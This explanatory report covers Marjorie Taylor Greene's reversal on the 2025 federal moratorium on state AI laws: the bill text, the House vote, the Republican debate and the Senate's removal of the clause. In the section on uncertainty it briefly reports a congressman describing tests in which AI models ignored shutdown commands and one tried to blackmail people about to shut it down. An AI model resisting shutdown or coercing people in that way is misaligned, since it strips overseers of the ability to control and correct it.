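# Marjorie Taylor Greene's turn against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

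## What was the moratorium, and how did Greene come to vote for it?

On May 22, 2025, the United States House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages that contained President Donald Trump's main legislative programme. One clause, usually called the moratorium, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill. On June 3 she wrote on the social network X that she had not known of the clause, and that she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it. The Senate struck the clause on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

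Greene was then in her third term and one of Trump's best-known allies in Congress. She belonged to the nationalist wing of his supporters, the MAGA ("Make America Great Again") populists, who are hostile to large technology companies.

### Why a budget bill

The moratorium, a ban on enforcing state AI laws, was in a budget bill because of the Senate's rules. Most bills there need 60 votes to end debate, more than the Republicans had. Reconciliation, a procedure for measures on spending, revenue and the debt limit, needs only a simple majority. But under the Byrd Rule, senators may object to a provision that is not primarily budgetary. If the presiding officer, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, upholds the objection, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025), who were sympathetic to a moratorium,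 thought this one most vulnerable on two of the rule's six tests because it might have no effect on the federal budget, or only an incidental one.

The House drafters seem to have anticipated this. They put the moratorium in a section that begins by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, cites Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Zweifel-Keegan thought the committee was preparing to argue that a tangle of state laws would slow the spread of the products the department was to buy, but expected critics to find the link contrived.

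The moratorium was also a case of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. It included no federal AI rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended, though Congress could still have written some later.

### From a think tank to the House text

The idea of a moratorium was about a year old. On May 29, 2024, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He counted more than 700 federal and state proposals on AI and wanted Congress to delay them while lawmakers learned which problems needed new laws. His main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce.

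Thierer (2025), *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, presented the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in comments dated April 3 and addressed to its chairman, Brett Guthrie, and his privacy working group. Thierer wrote that full preemption would be better but that Congress might not agree on what a federal framework should contain. A moratorium would avoid that disagreement. On May 8 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked a panel of technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" on state regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI was unsure what the phrase meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Three days later Guthrie released his committee's budget text, which included a ten-year moratorium.

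The timing and shared vocabulary make it likely, though not certain, that Guthrie's staff worked from Thierer's paper. The House version was blunter than the original. Thierer had wanted to restrain new federal mandates as well as state ones, but the House text bound only states and localities. It also named none of the fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement, for which Thierer had said a federal standard would need carve-outs. In a post that Hendrix quoted, Thierer was still describing the moratorium as a limit on *new* state enactments, but the House text covered "any law or regulation", including those already in force.

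### What it barred, and what it left standing

In the version of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, the moratorium is subsection (c) of section 43201. Under it, no state or political subdivision "may enforce" a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced them until ten years after the federal bill took effect. The same applied to existing laws, such as the broad AI law that Colorado adopted in 2024.

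The moratorium defined its terms broadly. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system could be a process built on statistical modelling or data analytics, without AI in the usual sense, as long as it issued a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision. Much ordinary software for ranking loan or job applicants seems to fit that definition.

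Paragraph (2) listed what states could still enforce, with an exception for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The House added that exception and the words about interstate commerce after the committee stage. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

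A law with only civil penalties had to meet stricter conditions to be exempt. Its primary purpose and effect had to be to promote AI, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining processes such as permitting, zoning and procurement. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as those on design, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law imposed them in the same way on comparable systems without AI. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

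How much this saved depends on whether a state law had to meet all of these conditions or only one. Frazier and Thierer list them as separate exceptions, any one of which would exempt a law. On that reading, an ordinary consumer protection statute is safe because it treats products with and without AI alike. But the bill joins the conditions with "and". Read literally, it would not exempt the consumer protection statute, because no legislature passed that kind of law to promote AI.

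The statute might also survive because the ban applied only to laws that regulate AI, and a court could well decide that a statute that never mentions AI does not regulate it. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might favor that reading if they found the wording ambiguous, because courts presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's main defender in the House, gave a similar assurance at a hearing on May 21. General laws were therefore probably safe, although less clearly so than the defenders claimed, while civil laws written specifically to restrain AI were not.

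### The vote and the post

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present", according to the official tally in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). The tally carries that date because the House was still in the previous day's session when it voted. Every yes came from a Republican, while two Republicans voted no and a third voted "present". Greene voted yes, according to the Washington Examiner (2025). She later said that she disliked the bill's cost but saw it as a "critical step" towards what Trump's voters had asked for.

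Greene's post of June 3 began, "Full transparency, I did not know about this section on pages 278-279". She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights, warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, and wrote that she "would have voted NO" had she known. Nitzberg (2025) spoke to her by telephone the next day for *Marjorie Taylor Greene sounds alarm over AI provision*, a Fox News report. She told him that a representative ought to be humble enough to admit "that maybe I've made a mistake", and that the issue mattered far more than her having "missed reading a little clause". She also partly blamed her party, saying she should have "been able to trust Republicans" not to destroy federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states.

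### Could she have known?

Guthrie made the clause public on Sunday, May 11, eleven days before the vote. Before the committee met that Tuesday, the trade publication Government Executive, in *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025), had reported a moratorium "tucked inside the text".

Democrats attacked the moratorium at once. At the House Energy and Commerce Committee's session of May 13 and 14, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to remove it and called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", as Privacy Daily reported in *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Kathy Castor of Florida read out letters of protest from civil society groups. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records that Pallone's amendment failed 24 to 29. Greene did not sit on the committee.

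Warnings about the moratorium continued, and not only from Democrats. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cites a May 16 statement against it by South Carolina's Republican attorney general and another on May 19 from a coalition that included technology workers, teachers and artists. On May 21, the day before the vote, Republicans and Democrats argued over the moratorium at a subcommittee hearing on AI. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have it struck before the bill reached the floor, but the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, turned her down, according to the IAPP.

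Greene said in her defence that members "don't get the full bill text until very close to the time to vote", as quoted in the Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill* (2025). That is a fair description of that week. The Rules Committee began its hearing at 1 a.m. on May 21 without the manager's amendment, a package of last-minute changes negotiated by party leaders. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’ heads for the House floor* reports that the updated text came out a little over 19 hours later. *House Passes Trump Agenda Bill in Early Morning Vote* (Lord and Wilson, 2025) reports that the committee approved the bill at 10:40 p.m., floor debate began before midnight, and the final vote came just before 7 a.m. Members therefore had the finished bill for less than eleven hours, all of them overnight, before the vote.

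But the late package reportedly covered matters such as Medicaid, tax deductions and public land. The ten-year ban on enforcement had been in the text since May 11, and the known changes to its wording narrowed it. The lateness of the final text can explain why a member missed something new in it, but not why a member missed the moratorium. It was also possible to read the whole thing, at least by one colleague's account. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, tells the House around midnight that he has read both the bill and the manager's amendment.

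Greene could have made a better excuse by citing the bill's table of contents. Several health provisions have titles that begin with "Moratorium", but section 43201, which contains the ban, is titled "Artificial intelligence and information technology modernization initiative". A member or aide who skimmed the headings would have taken it for a computer purchase. The ban starts on the section's second page, and most of the attention that week was on taxes and spending.

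So Greene could have known about the moratorium before she voted, and her staff arguably should have. But no earlier statement of hers has come to light that contradicts her claim that she didn't, and she had little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing admission.

Missing the moratorium clause embarrassed Greene. Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, wrote "You have one job" and added, with an expletive, that the job was to read the bill. The conservative commentator Dana Loesch told her much the same. Raw Story's *'Watch carefully': Marjorie Taylor Greene doubles down in new 'warning'* (2025) quoted another critic, Gregory Minchak of the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, who asked whether she had ignored her briefing papers or her legislative director had not given her any. Few members read 1,000 pages themselves, and they rely on such staff to catch clauses like this one. Greene does not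 seem to have answered him. On the House floor on June 4, she offered her own case as a lesson and urged members of both parties to "watch carefully the bills that we pass".

Greene was not the only Republican who voted for the bill without knowing everything in it. Mike Flood of Nebraska admitted at a town hall that a different clause, one limiting the power of federal courts to enforce contempt orders, "was unknown to me when I voted for that bill". In *Congressman Mike Flood tells crowd he didn't read portions*, 3 News Now reported that Don Bacon, another Nebraska Republican, had known about the clause but voted for the bill anyway, and was content for the Senate to remove it.

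Greene said she would have voted against the bill had she known about the moratorium. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, so her switch alone would have defeated it. It probably would not have come to that. The manager's amendment was meant to hold the changes that Speaker Mike Johnson had promised to reluctant Republicans, as NOTUS explained in *Rules Committee Stumbles Toward the Finish Line*, and a member who had found the moratorium by May 20 could have demanded its removal in exchange for her vote. By June 3 the bill was in the Senate, and Greene could only threaten to oppose it in the next House vote.

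## Why did Greene object, and how did other Republicans answer her?

Greene made most of her case in three days. After her June 3 post, she spoke on the House floor on June 4 and talked the same day to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. On June 5 she questioned witnesses at a House Oversight Committee hearing on the federal government's use of AI. The replies came mainly from her own side: Speaker Mike Johnson, Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina joined them in July. Greene made at least five arguments, which she tended to run together, and some were much stronger than others.

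### States' rights and small government

In her floor speech, published in the Congressional Record (2025) as "Protecting Federalism", Greene called federalism "the very foundation of this country" and told the House not to destroy it for the sake of one industry. In a post quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she advised her party, "We should be reducing federal power and preserving state power".

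Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. He reasoned that one light set of federal rules burdens a company less than fifty sets of state rules. Greene answered on X that tying the states' hands for ten years was a "big government power grab" that made the United States "no different than China", as Collymore reported in *US Rep. MTG remains vocally opposed to the AI clause*.

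Sacks judged government by how many rules a company must obey, while Greene cared about which level of government holds the power. Republicans had long used both standards, usually without having to choose between them. The moratorium forced a choice because it would have reduced regulation by letting Washington overrule the states.

Johnson replied that Greene had exaggerated the loss. Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, quotes him as saying that states could still pass "criminal laws and laws of general applicability", and so "we're not taking away states' rights". He was roughly correct about what the states would keep, but Representative Jay Obernolte had already described the limit more exactly. He told Privacy Daily (2025) in May that general consumer laws would remain enforceable "as long as they don't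 specifically target artificial intelligence". That condition supports much of Greene's point, because under the moratorium a state could have enforced a rule aimed specifically at AI only by attaching criminal penalties.

Higgins went further than Johnson. According to the hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he pointed out that states could still debate, pass and sign AI laws, and said the federal government was only "asking for a pause on enforcement".

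He was right about the first part, and Greene's wording was loose. The House text barred only enforcement, but she told the House that the clause would take away the states' right "to make laws or regulate AI". At the hearing she read the clause aloud, including the words "may enforce", and then said again that states would be unable to make laws. In practice the difference between barring laws and barring their enforcement is small, since few companies change a product to obey a law that nobody can enforce against them.

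Higgins was wrong to call the clause a request. "No state or political subdivision thereof may enforce" is a prohibition, and a state could not have declined it. Soon afterwards, while correcting Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a witness, Higgins himself said that the clause "would prohibit the enforcement" of state rules. He also spoke of "new AI laws", although the ban covered existing ones too.

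Greene made a plainer error at the same hearing. She said that, as far as she knew, nobody in either party had brought up the clause while the bill was going through the House, but Frank Pallone had tried to remove it in committee three weeks earlier.

### What Congress may do and what it should do

Higgins's better argument was that AI is "by nature" interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and commercial AI easily fits that description. Sacks later spelled this out while defending another federal plan. In a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, he described a model "developed in state A, trained in state B, inferenced in state C", where inference means running the finished model to answer users. *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Senator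 Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had made the same general point in May.

Greene asked each of the five witnesses whether they supported federalism, yes or no. One witness, Thierer, said yes, but called it "a two-sided coin" of states' rights and interstate commerce. Greene replied that the Constitution was clear: "It is one side, state rights or none."

That is legally wrong. The Constitution reserves powers to the states, but it also gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, which Congress has used many times to displace state law. Thierer's model, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, is one example.

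A narrower legal objection was available, though Greene does not seem to have raised it. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot dictate what state legislatures may enact. To override state law, a federal statute has to regulate private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The moratorium bound the states and set no federal rules for companies, so a state might have challenged it on this ground. The challenge would have been difficult, because in the same decision the Court approved of a federal ban on state regulation of airline rates and routes. It reasoned that the ban in effect gave airlines a right to operate free of such regulation, and a court could have read the moratorium the same way.

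Congress probably had the power to pass something like the moratorium, so Greene's argument is best understood as one about whether it should. That is still a serious argument, and other Republicans also thought Congress should hold back. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*, wanted to let states experiment because AI was so complex and he had no faith in "our ability to write laws here". Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, a former state legislator, thought that states had a role but that a technology used across state lines needed a federal standard. He compared AI to privacy, where even insurance companies, which the states regulate, were asking for a federal standard.

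### Ten years of an unknown technology

Greene's second argument was that "we don't know what AI is going to be", as she told the Daily Signal. She added that even the people who make AI could not say whether it would "kill us all". At the hearing she asked the witnesses whether they could predict AI one, five or ten years ahead. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had just called the moratorium "nutty", answered "Not a chance". None of the other witnesses could either, including Thierer.

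The moratorium's supporters shared Greene's premise that nobody can foresee AI, but they saw it as a reason to delay state laws. Thierer argued for a "learning period" on these grounds, since a state that legislates early may well regulate the wrong thing.

The length of the ban and the difficulty of undoing it favor Greene's side. A state legislature can amend a bad AI law at its next session. To lift the moratorium early, Congress would have had to pass another law, and then either the president would have had to sign it or Congress would have had to override his veto. Uncertainty is a good reason to prefer the mistake that is easier to correct, so it supports a short pause better than a long one. Ten years is a very long time in AI, and Johnson and Higgins did not defend that choice of length.

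Some of Greene's unease went beyond regulation. She told the hearing that she was "pro humanity" and "not pro transhumanity", meaning that she rejected the use of technology to remake human beings. Other conservative Republicans on the committee were also uneasy about AI and related technology. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania described tests in which AI models ignored shutdown commands, and one in which a model tried to blackmail people who appeared to be about to shut it down. He could not understand why the committee was encouraging the use of such systems in nuclear security. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida worried that brain implants would create an enhanced elite. Neither took a position on the moratorium in those remarks, but neither sounded eager to give AI companies ten years without state regulation.

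### Jobs in Georgia

One of Greene's objections concerned jobs in her own district. She represented a manufacturing area where she put unemployment at 2.8 or 2.9 per cent, and she thought AI and robotics could give it one of the highest rates in the country. She compared the danger to factories moving abroad, which had "destroyed small towns, their economies" and families, she wrote in the post that Collymore quotes. She told the hearing that "people are going to go hungry" if Georgia could not protect their jobs.

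Her Republican critics mostly did not address this argument. Thierer came closest to replying, earlier in the hearing, when he answered a Democrat. He said that forecasters ten years before had put radiologists first among the workers AI would replace, and that there were now more radiologists than ever. His example is a fair warning against confident forecasts, including Greene's, for which she cited no data, but it does not show that factory workers will fare as well as radiologists. Schneier expected real job losses, starting with junior lawyers, and wondered where senior lawyers would come from if nobody trained as a junior.

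Under the moratorium, Georgia could probably still have kept and expanded unemployment benefits, retraining and general rules on layoffs, because these do not single out AI. It probably could not have enforced a law against replacing workers with AI, or a special tax on companies that did so. Greene did not name a law of either kind that she wanted Georgia to pass. She was defending the state's freedom to act later, when it knew how bad the job losses were, and the moratorium would have removed the most direct ways of acting.

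Greene also made a weaker complaint about property. She wrote that using eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use, to "link the future Skynet" was "not very Republican". Skynet is the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The moratorium did not extend the government's eminent domain power.

### Would most states have regulated lightly?

Greene also predicted that most states would not regulate AI much. Governors want AI jobs, she told the Daily Signal, so "they'll have very few laws or regulations". Others would regulate more, "but that's the states' rights". This prediction is hard to reconcile with her argument about jobs, because a state that keeps its laws few to attract AI companies is unlikely to stop those companies' products from replacing its workers. The two arguments are consistent only if her point was that states should decide, whatever they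 chose.

Johnson said that if "some of the deep blue states", meaning the most Democratic ones, overregulated AI, the country could fall behind "our enemies, China and others". Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, made a similar argument in The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. He warned against a patchwork of state laws and said that in China "they're not doing this on a province level". He said the Chinese Communist Party would speed up while Americans held themselves back.

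The concern about a patchwork of state AI laws had some basis. State lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to PolitiFact, but The Dispatch reported that they had passed only dozens by July. That gives Greene's prediction some support.

A patchwork of state laws can still be a problem for a company that sells one product nationwide, because it has to worry about the strictest large state, however relaxed the others are. Small companies may find this hardest. Shah, a software entrepreneur who testified at the hearing, tried to say that he supported states' rights but that a young company needed help dealing with fifty states, and Greene cut him off and asked for a yes or no.

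Johnson's picture of the regulators was incomplete, because Republicans were also writing AI laws. MeriTalk noted that Utah, Senator John Curtis's state, had enacted one, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep Tennessee's protections against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people. At the June 5 hearing, Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, entered into the record a new Arizona law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, along with an article that he offered as evidence that states could regulate AI responsibly. His example shows that a conservative could trust his own legislature with AI, but it does not count against the final House text, under which the Arizona law would have survived because it carried criminal penalties.

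Johnson told the Daily Signal that some of the analysis behind his position was classified, and that members could receive it only in a secure room. Outsiders cannot judge that material, and it may well contain good reasons to fear Chinese progress in AI. But Greene did not dispute that the United States had to compete. They disagreed over whether state laws would slow American companies enough to matter, and most of the evidence on that, such as the laws and the cost of complying with them, would be public.

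### A federal law that nobody had seen

Johnson's last assurance was that Congress would act. He said there was "a federal response that's appropriate here" and that Congress could provide it in a way that protected federalism. Greene replied that she had not read that bill yet, and asked whether she was supposed to "destroy federalism with the promise of 'We are going to regulate it'".

Greene's best argument was probably that legislators should read a bill before voting on it, though she had not done so before her own vote on May 22. Sacks wrote that Republicans should support a "moderate and innovation-friendly regulatory regime at the federal level" and added, "That is the case here." But the House text contained no federal AI rules. Blackburn had noticed the same gap in May, when she said that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive".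 *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill* (Caldwell, 2025) presents her remark alongside the exchange between Greene and Sacks.

There was little reason to expect the federal law soon. Even Thierer had warned that Congress might not agree on one. In July, The Dispatch found that only one of that year's AI bills in Congress had passed committee, and that none amounted to a comprehensive framework.

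The moratorium might also have made a federal law less likely. Companies wanted one national standard largely because they feared fifty state ones, so if state laws were blocked, they would have had less reason to ask Congress to act. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the Republican chair of the Senate AI Caucus, thought the moratorium fight was useful for roughly this reason. It showed Congress that many states wanted to write their own rules, and he hoped this would push AI developers and patent holders towards a single policy.

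Later events make Greene's caution look sensible. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two months later he successfully lobbied Trump not to sign a federal order on AI, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks could have opposed that order and still wanted a different federal law. But a state that had given up its powers in 2025 in return for federal rules would have been waiting for them while Sacks, one of the people who had recommended that bargain, worked to stop a federal measure.

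Greene wrote that Republicans "must address AI separately" from the budget bill, which suggests that she could have accepted some federal AI law if she had been able to read it and vote on it as a separate bill.

### Two claims to "America First"

Both sides used Trump's slogan, "America First". Sacks called a light federal regime "the America First position". Greene wrote that she bled America First, and in a July 1 post she welcomed the moratorium's defeat as a win for "the America First agenda" (Newsmax, *Rep. Greene*, 2025). They also agreed about China. Greene told the House that American AI companies could and should compete with it, and that "America can beat China economically".

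They disagreed about whom to trust. Sacks believed the country would win through its companies, and that the danger came from people who wanted to restrain them. Collymore reports that he named "WokeAI", European-style regulation and Dustin Moskovitz, a Silicon Valley billionaire whom he accused of spreading alarm to gain influence over AI policy. Greene saw the moratorium as "a gift to Big Tech". She was being asked to trust party leaders, who had just put the clause into a bill without her noticing, and to protect an industry whose future nobody could predict.

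Some on Greene's side did not share that hostility to technology companies. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian, simply disliked "the federal government telling states they can or cannot do anything". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was closer to her, and asked whether the country would have any accountants, factory workers or truck drivers left. Vice President JD Vance sympathized with both sides. He feared that an American pause would leave the country dependent on Chinese AI and doubted that millions of truck drivers would lose their jobs, but he thought AI companions could become "profoundly dark".

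Greene distrusted White House staff, but not Trump. She told the Daily Signal that she questioned where the clause had come from because, she said, White House staff had written the bill "hand in hand" with the House committees. She offered no evidence that they had written this part. When Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Thierer at the hearing whether he had helped to develop the clause, he said "Not that language" and referred her to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Greene continued to describe herself as one of Trump's most loyal allies. Johnson had already told reporters that the president supported the moratorium "in its current form".

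## How did the Senate come to strike the moratorium, and what part did Greene play?

On June 5, the day Greene told the House Oversight Committee that she would vote no "because of this clause", Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee published a replacement for the House version of the moratorium. Greene probably did not influence the rewrite. According to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, called the House clause "sound policy" in late May but already doubted that it would get past the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of such bills.

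### A condition on broadband money

The House text forbade states to enforce AI laws. Under Cruz's text, a state that enforced such laws during a ten-year period would instead lose federal broadband money. This gave the clause a budgetary purpose. It also gave states a choice, at least in form. Representative Clay Higgins had mistakenly read the House text as offering one.

The amount of money at stake determined whether states had a real choice. According to the Texas Tribune, the condition applied to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. Critics read the text as letting the government take back a state's earlier grants if the state accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law. Cruz maintained that his revisions had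 removed that danger. Most states could have done without a share of the $500 million, but few would have wanted to risk their share of the $42 billion.

The Senate parliamentarian accepted Cruz's version on June 22, according to *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*, a bulletin from the law firm Mintz. Cruz now called it a "temporary pause". Later that week the parliamentarian was still considering the dispute over the $42 billion, but the clause stayed in the bill.

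Opponents now needed votes to strike the moratorium, which some had counted on the Byrd Rule to remove. In early June, IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases* reported that Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, thought it was "likely to come out".

### Forty-seven plus four

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and independents. An amendment to remove the clause needed a majority of those voting. If all 47 on the Democratic side supported it, it would still need four Republicans, because a tie would defeat it. Three other amendments to the budget bill failed 50 to 50 on the night of the vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

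By late June four Republican senators openly opposed the moratorium: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Hawley and Blackburn had spoken out in May. Paul had joined them by June 12, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). PYMNTS (2025) reported that Blackburn, Hawley and Paul wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, on June 25, asking him to drop the clause. Hawley planned to offer an amendment if the clause reached the floor, and Paul told The Texas Tribune that he would support one.

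On paper, the moratorium had already lost, but only by one vote, and Blackburn's opposition was conditional. She told Axios (2025) that she was "willing to work with Chairman Cruz" as long as states could keep protecting their citizens until a national standard existed.

### Governors, legislators and a podcast

State officials began objecting before Greene did. Forty attorneys general had written to Congress by June 3. That morning, 260 state legislators published their own letter. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Advocacy groups had organised the letter, and they must have started well before Greene's post later that day, because collecting 260 signatures across 50 states takes time.

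The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives that had expelled Greene in 2023, also wrote in June asking for the clause to be removed. There is no direct evidence that its members were following her lead, though they could have been.

On June 27, seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote to Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson. The signers included Brian Kemp of Georgia (Greene's state), Bill Lee of Tennessee (Blackburn's) and Jeff Landry of Louisiana (Johnson's). They praised the budget bill and endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", which made it hard to dismiss them as opponents of the president. They described the clause as though it were still a flat prohibition, without mentioning that a state could keep its laws by forgoing the money. That omission mattered less if Cantwell was right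 about the $42 billion.

Meanwhile Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was campaigning against the clause on his *War Room* podcast. His guest on June 23 was Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, an advocacy group. Davis told listeners that the moratorium gave large technology companies "the green light to censor conservatives", because it would weaken laws in Florida and Texas against the removal of conservatives' posts. Greene had argued mainly from federalism and jobs, while Davis raised a grievance more familiar to the same audience and asked them to telephone their senators.

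In Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis says he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, against pressure from David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. This is Davis's own account, but it fits Trump's public conduct, since Axios found that the president "never said anything specific" about the ban.

### A deal for five years

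Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, the unauthorised use of a person's likeness and some deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Cruz meant the likeness exemption to cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice and which Nashville's music industry had championed.

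The deal left the known opponents without Blackburn and with 50 votes, so an amendment to strike the clause would have failed on a tie. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that on June 30 Republicans seemed closer to keeping the moratorium than before.

Opponents soon found a flaw in the exemptions. To qualify, a state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, but a law written to restrain AI burdens AI more than anything else. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made this argument in a statement that Cantwell's side published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought that even the ELVIS Act would fail the test. A court might have upheld such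 laws, reasoning that Congress would hardly exempt a kind of law by name and then treat its ordinary effects as undue. Still, Blackburn had traded her vote for these protections with no guarantee that they would hold.

Conservatives objected too. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office "in outrage". On the evening of June 30, Blackburn withdrew her support. She said the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law before it restrained the states.

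### Ninety-nine votes

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Blackburn then introduced a separate one with Cantwell, which Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, co-sponsored, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

Cruz withdrew the compromise on the Senate floor. He said that it "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed its failure on "outside interests", including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025) note in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

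Cruz then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. A report in The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, has him acknowledging that many senators would rather avoid a vote on the question. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1 and adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, who also opposed the wider budget bill, voted no. Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, the amendment removed the ten-year version, along with the $500 million.

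The vote tally greatly overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike his own clause, but within weeks he was telling reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" return, according to The Dispatch. Mike Rounds of South Dakota also voted to strike it, though he had told NOTUS in May, "I support the concept". Most of the Republican senators NOTUS interviewed at the time liked the policy's aim. Mark Beall, who lobbied against the clause for the AI Policy Network, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". After that, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have offended his governor and parents' groups and gained nothing.

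A fairer estimate starts with the senators who had committed themselves. The 47 on the Democratic side, the four Republican critics and Collins make 52. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, whom the Congressional Record lists as a later co-sponsor of the amendment, makes 53. John Cornyn of Texas had also voiced concern about the moratorium's effect on his state's new AI law. A hard-fought vote on the ten-year version might therefore have ended near 53 to 47, still a defeat for Cruz, but a narrow one that a better deal could have reversed.

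### Was Greene the first Republican to object?

The Dispatch called Greene's June 3 post "the first significant vocal opposition from a Republican member". That is wrong if "member" means any member of Congress. According to the IAPP, Senators Blackburn and Hawley both spoke out in the hours before the House vote of May 22, Blackburn at a Senate hearing and Hawley with a promise to do "everything I can to kill" the clause. Their objections were significant because both would have a vote on the clause, and one of them eventually led the effort to remove it.

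In Washington, though, "member" often means a House member. The claim may well be right in that sense, because no earlier public objection from a House Republican is known.

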